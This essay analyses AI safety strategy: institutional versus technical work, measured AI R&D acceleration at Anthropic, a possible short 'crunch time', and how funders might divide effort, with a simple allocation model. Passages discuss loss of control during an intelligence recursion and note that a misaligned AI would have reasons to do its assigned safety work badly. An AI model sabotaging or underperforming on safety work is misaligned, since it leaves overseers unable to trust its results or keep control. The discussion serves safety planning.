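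Casper reasons that if humanity survives the arrival of highly transformative AI, either one coalition will monopolise it or it will spread. He thinks a monopoly is unlikely, because no country took over the world in the 1940s even though nuclear weapons might have made some form of global control possible. If AI spreads, some of the people developing it will almost inevitably be malicious or reckless. Better alignment would do little to protect everyone else from them, and it could make deliberate misuse more harmful. Nuclear technology already does what its users want, whether that is generating power or destroying cities, and the danger of nuclear war remains because of institutions. Casper therefore wants the community to focus on government capacity, transparency, accountability and disaster preparation.

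The nuclear comparison is convincing about misuse but much less convincing about losing control, because a bomb has no goals and doesn't resist being dismantled. One commenter complained that Casper had left out the danger AI safety was founded to address, an AGI with goals of its own.

Another commenter, Steven Byrnes, objected to setting institutional work against technical work. He thinks that to avoid extinction, people must either never build superintelligence, or both find adequate safety practices and make sure that developers follow them. He draws a comparison with laboratories that study dangerous viruses. Inventing better containment isn't a waste of time, even though some labs may take too few precautions. One group can improve the equipment and make it cheaper while another campaigns for its use. Byrnes also questioned who Casper was arguing against, since MIRI itself had moved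 from technical alignment to governance.

Casper answered that he was mainly addressing the leading AI companies and their allies, and wasn't arguing against the existence of alignment solutions. But he also thought it more likely than not that people were already good enough at alignment. This goes well beyond Hendrycks and Woodside, who want a dozen technical research areas alongside the institutional work. Byrnes accepts Casper's case for stronger institutions but doesn't share his confidence about alignment.

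A third commenter rejected the word "neverending" and expected a "crunch time of a few decades", after which people alive today would have little influence over the outcome. By then, the commenter thought, humanity would have handed control to successors, perhaps AI systems or people with greatly enhanced intelligence, who would be competent enough to solve most of today's coordination problems. Casper replied that he doubted AI would lead ordinary institutions to lose control to a small regime, and that such views could easily justify harmful actions. The commenter answered that the argument assumed only that greater intelligence makes coordination easier, not that a small regime would take control.

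It is far from certain that the commenter is right, since two governments may understand each other perfectly and still want the same territory. Even if so, a few decades leaves plenty of time for gradual work. People also have to decide how to hand over control, and to whom, while today's institutions still matter. The objection does change which institutions deserve effort, because one that takes fifty years to mature would arrive too late.

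Another reader found Casper's view plausible, particularly for anyone who thinks survival depends on a fairly long pause in AI development. The halt MIRI proposes would be such a pause, and it would need institutions that could enforce it for decades.

### Shared methods, different premises

*Reshaping the AI Industry* (2022), a LessWrong post, starts from a pessimism similar to Yudkowsky's and reaches a conclusion close to that of Hendrycks and Woodside. It argues that if alignment is too hard for the small safety community to solve in time, that community should try to change the industry instead. A safety method that made training 10% more expensive would do little good if companies declined to use it. The post repeats an estimate that other AI research outweighs safety research by about 49 to 1. At that ratio, the hours spent on safety would roughly double if every AI researcher gave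 it an extra 2% of their time.

The post credits *Pragmatic AI Safety* as a major influence and recommends a varied set of projects that put people in a better position whatever happens next. The two disagree about safety research that makes AI more capable as a side effect. Hendrycks and Woodside want researchers to avoid this, while the post accepts it if the researcher would otherwise have advanced capabilities at least as fast. The post argues that the safety community is too small for its contribution to capabilities to matter much.

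One commenter replied that winning over the whole industry would only delay a dangerous system, because chips would get cheaper and ideas would spread until somebody built one in a basement. Yudkowsky had made much the same point about powerful actors holding back. The post's writer agreed that someone would still have to solve alignment, but expected a reformed industry to do it. The delay is much more valuable if researchers can use it to solve alignment.

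Participants then discussed how an aligned AI would prevent anyone from ever building an unaligned one. One guessed that it would watch everyone and step in when necessary. Another called this global totalitarianism and preferred to take other chances. This is a serious drawback of relying entirely on a pivotal act. Even if the act succeeded, whoever controlled the AI could gain power over everyone, and few institutions would be able to object.

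Hendrycks himself has since written about a possible decisive period. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) plan for an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if this sped up overall progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. They write that people may have only one chance to get this right, because if they lost control, they could not go back to a safer arrangement.

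Hendrycks and colleagues also accept much of MIRI's second step. They agree that nobody can safely run repeated large-scale tests of the later stages of a recursion, so the usual cycle of trial and error works less well. They think people are highly likely to lose control if they start a recursion at full speed with existing safeguards. Yet they reject the idea of a single technical solution. They compare a recursion to a large institution that can drift from its purpose and that people have to keep steering as new problems appear.

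They also criticise proposals for a voluntary moratorium. Armies want the capabilities that would trigger the pause, and without a way to verify compliance, each country would suspect its rivals of continuing in secret. Instead they propose deterrence, in which a country that tries to dominate through AI can expect others to sabotage its project. They also propose controls on chips to keep terrorists from getting them.

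This criticism only partly applies to MIRI's off switch, which would include monitoring and enforcement. Both plans require governments to know where the chips are. MIRI's governance team worries that deterrence will fail if projects become harder to see or sabotage, and asks how countries might move from mutual threats to a verified agreement. The main disagreement is whether rival powers would accept and keep such an agreement.

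Continual control during a recursion would need far faster institutions than governments have now. If AI development ran at ten times its normal pace, an oversight board that met every three months would face two and a half years' worth of progress between meetings. Before the recursion began, the board would have to decide who could stop the work in the meantime.

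## How to divide effort between present work and a possible decisive period

A funder or researcher can decide how to spend the next year without settling the argument with MIRI. But they need a rough view of how concentrated the important decisions will be, which work can wait, how to split their effort, and how much of the work would still be useful if their forecast turned out wrong. It helps to answer these questions in order, because each answer informs the next.

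### Step 1: judge how concentrated the decisions are

A short decisive period is more likely if AI speeds up AI research. The best evidence so far is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR spent eleven weeks studying internal data at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and interviewed about fifteen employees. It estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic had been improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI probably accounted for most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80%.

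The figure is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the test scores, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, provides some support, with three of four measures of AI ability showing a speed-up. This support isn't fully independent, because METR's main measure is Anthropic's own version of one of Epoch's.

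A doubling of overall progress would mean that AI is helping researchers far more than twofold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works this out with a simple model. Progress comes partly from using more computing power to train models and partly from better methods. If only the methods have sped up, they must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments, and if the two matter equally,

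speed of finding methods = √(labour × experiments)

If experiments are held fixed, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra guesses the figure is now about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report twelve. If the process feeds on itself, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. The model is very rough, and Cotra says substantially higher or lower figures are plausible.

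Ajeya Cotra described what such a period might look like on the 80,000 Hours podcast in February 2026, when she was an adviser at the foundation Open Philanthropy. In her account, crunch time begins when AI has automated all or nearly all of AI research. By default, people might then have about twelve months before there is a superintelligence that nobody can control. She wants them to use that time to move AI labour from building better AI to protective work, such as alignment research, fixing security flaws and defending against engineered diseases. She also hopes for a pause at that point, because she doesn't think twelve months is enough. Her plan requires a window that people can see coming and that lasts at least six months or so, and AI that is good at more than AI research. It fails if AI goes from useful to superintelligent within days.

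Fast change could require many decisions rather than a single decisive one. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the research organisation Forethought argues that AI could bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years. It expects many separate challenges, including new weapons, leaders who use AI to seize power, disputes over resources in space, and the question of what people owe to digital beings. At ten times the historical pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and the people handling it would have thought no faster. If Forethought is right, even a perfect plan for preventing an AI takeover would address only one of these challenges, and improving decision-making in general would be more valuable because it would help with all of them.

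It may also be hard to tell when the period has started. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July, though it agreed that they posed little catastrophic risk. Anthropic has another threshold for dramatic acceleration, which applies when the company observes or expects progress at twice its earlier pace, plausibly because of AI. Cotra thought on 6 November that Anthropic had already crossed it. Four days later, in an amended securities filing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models. Specialists with access to the same company's data can therefore disagree for months about a signal defined in advance. Forethought suggests agreeing on a trigger, such as AI doing half of machine learning researchers'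 work, but someone would still have to measure it.

This step should produce a rough probability that most of the decisions a particular person can influence will fall in one short period. METR's findings should raise most people's estimates. Ryan Greenblatt, a well-informed forecaster, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). But the findings concern the pace of research and reveal little about who can influence the decisions. A university lecturer may have no influence on a twelve-month sprint inside Anthropic, so the lecturer's probability should be lower than that of someone who works there.

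### Step 2: ask what can wait

Some safety researchers expect to do nearly all the technical work late. In a forum discussion, one of them expected 90% of the "actual" work to happen after a company trains the first model that could cause a catastrophe and before it starts using that model internally. They reason that today's experiments use poor stand-ins for the dangerous system because it doesn't exist yet. Once it does, a few safety researchers will have to test it while each day of delay costs the company enormous revenue.

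The researcher took this as a reason to prepare now rather than wait. If time will be so scarce in the decisive period, it's worth spending months now to save days or even hours then. Suppose 60 days of preparation would save three days in that period. The preparation is worthwhile if a day then is worth more than 20 days now. By running experiments now, researchers can get an idea of which technique to try first, build reusable software, and learn who is good at which kind of work.

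Another participant replied that a weak experiment can be worse than none, because people may enter the critical interval with confident but wrong ideas. The researcher conceded the point. Someone else doubted there would be a distinct interval between training and use, since a company might keep adding and swapping parts until the system became dangerous without anyone noticing. Nobody gave a calculation behind the 90%, so it's best to treat it as one researcher's guess about technical work inside AI companies. It is a good reason not to put much trust in the exact results of today's experiments, but it doesn't apply to laws, institutions or the supply of trained people, which would take far longer than a few weeks to change.

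Which technical work can wait depends on what AI will be able to do by then. Forethought gives the example of searching for new drugs by hand, which has limited value if AI is about to do it much faster. Tasks with answers that a computer can check are better candidates for waiting than tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Cotra thinks that AI good at AI research could help fill such gaps, but it might do so only late in the window. She also points out that a misaligned AI would have reasons to do its safety work badly, so people have to work out how to check that work before they depend on it.

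Physical goods also take time to produce. An AI might quickly design a better mask but still be little help in manufacturing billions of them. Cotra suggests that people may need to specialise now in whatever AI will be worst at later, and gives stockpiling vaccines and protective equipment as a prime candidate.

Institutions are even slower. Forethought notes that treaties can take years to negotiate, political terms usually last years, and officials who will have to make decisions about superintelligence need time to learn the background. Some bargains can also be made only in advance. For example, the United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the power and resources after superintelligence to a 20% chance of having everything. They could agree to share while neither knows who will win, but the winner would have no reason to agree afterwards.

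Legislators who began drafting either of two American state AI laws at the start of Cotra's twelve-month window would probably have finished too late to help. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a 72-hour limit for reporting critical incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). The acceleration that METR measured dates from about October 2025, about three months before California's law came into force and more than a year before New York's takes effect.

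Both laws are mainly meant to increase transparency, which can also help people notice that the decisive period is starting. Cotra would like companies to publish their best internal test scores every three months, whether or not they release a product, and to report how many of their code changes were both written and reviewed by AI. Companies need to start disclosing this kind of information before the decisive period, because people need it to recognise that the period has begun.

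### Step 3: divide the effort

In their third post, Hendrycks and Woodside argue that the safety field as a whole should diversify, as investors do. One researcher may do best by specialising in the most promising approach, but a field that puts everything into one approach gets nothing if it fails. Under extreme uncertainty, they would put most weight on the general health of the field, such as the number of talented people in it. With a little less uncertainty, they would add a few big bets and many small ones. They also say the balance between targeted interventions, aimed at a particular system or actor, and broad ones should change as AI develops. In 2022 they leaned towards broad work, but wanted some targeted methods ready before anyone knew they were necessary.

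A commenter objected to the comparison with finance. Investors diversify because they will accept a lower average return to reduce variance, the spread between good and bad results. But the commenter argued that people trying to prevent extinction should care only about its total probability, so they should choose whichever option reduces that the most, even if its results vary widely. The commenter still thought a mix was probably right, mainly because people learn from trying several things, but did not think this was obvious.

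The commenter is right about variance. But there's a better reason for a mix, which is that each extra unit of effort usually achieves less than the one before. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a foundation has 100 units of money and holds x of them for a decisive period of probability p. It spends the rest now, and present work pays off only if the period doesn't come. If the value of each kind of work grows with the square root of the effort, the expected value is

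p√x + (1 − p)√(100 − x)

and the best amount to hold is

x = 100p² ÷ (p² + (1 − p)²)

| Probability of a decisive period | Units to hold | Units to spend now |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 16 | 84 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.7 | 84 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 99 | 1 |

At a probability of 0.7, holding 84 units gives an expected value of 7.6, while holding all 100 gives 7.0. The formula contains no penalty for variance. The foundation keeps some present work because the first 16 units spent there add more expected value than the last 16 units would add to the reserve.

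Returns can also rise with scale. If the formula uses squares instead of square roots, holding everything at a probability of 0.7 gives 7,000 and an even split gives 2,500, so the foundation should put everything on one side. The commenter gave two reasons this might happen. Research is very hard for someone working alone in a new area, so the first few colleagues may help a lot. Alignment work also might reduce the risk only once it is fully mature, so half-finished projects would do little good. Both are good reasons to give each project enough people to succeed, but weaker reasons for a whole field to choose between the present and the future, since each side has room for many full-sized projects.

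The table also overstates the case for holding money, because its figures assume that present work is worthless in a decisive period. If half the value of present work carries over and p is 0.7, the weight on present work rises from 0.3 to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65, and the best amount to hold falls from 84 units to 54. If instead none of it carries over, but the foundation has only an even chance of recognising the period in time, the weight on the reserve halves to 0.35, and the best amount to hold is 58. A funder may learn more by estimating how much value carries over and how likely it is to recognise the period than by arguing over whether p is 0.6 or 0.7.

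Saving money for crunch time helps only if the money can then buy what safety work needs. Cotra has considered whether Open Philanthropy should have billions of dollars ready to spend on computing power, so that AI could work on safety problems during crunch time. At the time, more than 80% of its grant money paid for salaries, and AI might soon do much of that work better. But she also worries that a company far ahead of its rivals might keep its best models to itself, in which case outsiders might be unable to buy what they needed. Some of the reserve would be more useful if spent now on negotiating access and trying out the work on a small scale.

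The best split for the field isn't necessarily the best split for each person in it. If the field has divided its effort evenly but should put 84 percent into the reserve, a new donor should give everything to the reserve until the balance changes. A researcher who is much better at one kind of work than another may be right to do only that.

### Step 4: check what survives a wrong forecast

Any division based on a forecast may look foolish in a few years, so it helps to ask which work would remain useful. In their second post, Hendrycks and Woodside observed that upheavals in machine learning regularly make most older techniques irrelevant. Someone worried about AI safety in the late 2000s could still have built a useful dataset, or brought in students who would be professors by 2022. Hendrycks and Woodside concluded that datasets, research communities and safety culture outlast changes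 in methods.

Datasets probably last less well than they hoped. Cotra points out that AI systems keep reaching the top scores on each generation of tests, so researchers have to write harder ones. In late 2023 she invited proposals for tests of AI agents. One of the resulting projects, a computer hacking test called Cybench, was a standard part of many evaluations by early 2026. That is a useful result, but over two years rather than ten or fifteen. People who know how to build such tests can also build the next ones.

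In 2022, Hendrycks and Woodside also forecast an upheaval in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for good results. The method was awkward to use, and large models had not yet transformed it. They thought the upheaval might make safety methods designed for reinforcement learning obsolete, and that work on deep learning in general was a safer bet. Since then, developers have used reinforcement learning to train the reasoning models that, according to Epoch AI, seem to have driven the recent acceleration. Newsroom America reports that it was behind the gains in coding and mathematics, which shows that it was still central in 2026.

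They were right that reinforcement learning would change a great deal, since developers now apply it to large language models that hardly resemble the game-playing and robotic systems of 2022. But a funder who ignored the subject because of their doubts would have missed a main training method of 2025 and 2026. Following their own advice to diversify would have limited the damage by keeping some people working on reinforcement learning. Those people could have applied what they knew about badly chosen rewards to the new systems, even if their old methods no longer worked.

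The plan that many safety researchers followed in 2024 did worse. *Have we already lost?* (2026), a LessWrong essay, describes its three stages. Companies would first buy time by promising to pause if their models became dangerous. Researchers would then get useful work out of AI that was powerful but not too powerful, using makeshift safeguards that only had to hold for models able to double or triple the speed of research. Finally, people would turn that work into technical and political solutions. One reader objected that this was one group's plan, and that others in the field had been working on different ones.

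The first stage has largely failed. The second part of *Have we already lost?*, whose writer had helped develop the idea of voluntary commitments, concluded that they seemed unlikely to hold. Most companies that followed Anthropic adopted weaker policies, and Anthropic later made its own much less strict. AI also advanced so fast that the writer could no longer rule out near-complete automation of coding by 2028. The most ambitious technical projects had not produced a major success, and the US government openly opposed AI safety as a cause. The field had also concentrated most of its talent in Anthropic, so its prospects depended heavily on one company's judgement. The writer still didn't think the field had lost, partly because makeshift alignment methods were working better than expected.

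The plan had also put money and people into evaluation, partly because a company can't keep a promise to pause at a dangerous level if nobody can measure that level. The evaluators were still there after companies weakened their promises, so METR could look for acceleration inside Anthropic in 2026. Its findings are useful whether or not any company ever pauses. Building skill at testing AI is a good example of work to fund under almost any forecast.

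The third stage received the least effort in 2024, and many people hoped to improvise it. Anyone saving money to buy AI labour in a decisive period is relying on that stage. They should spend some of the money now on having AI do safety research that people can still check, and on finding out how often the results are wrong.
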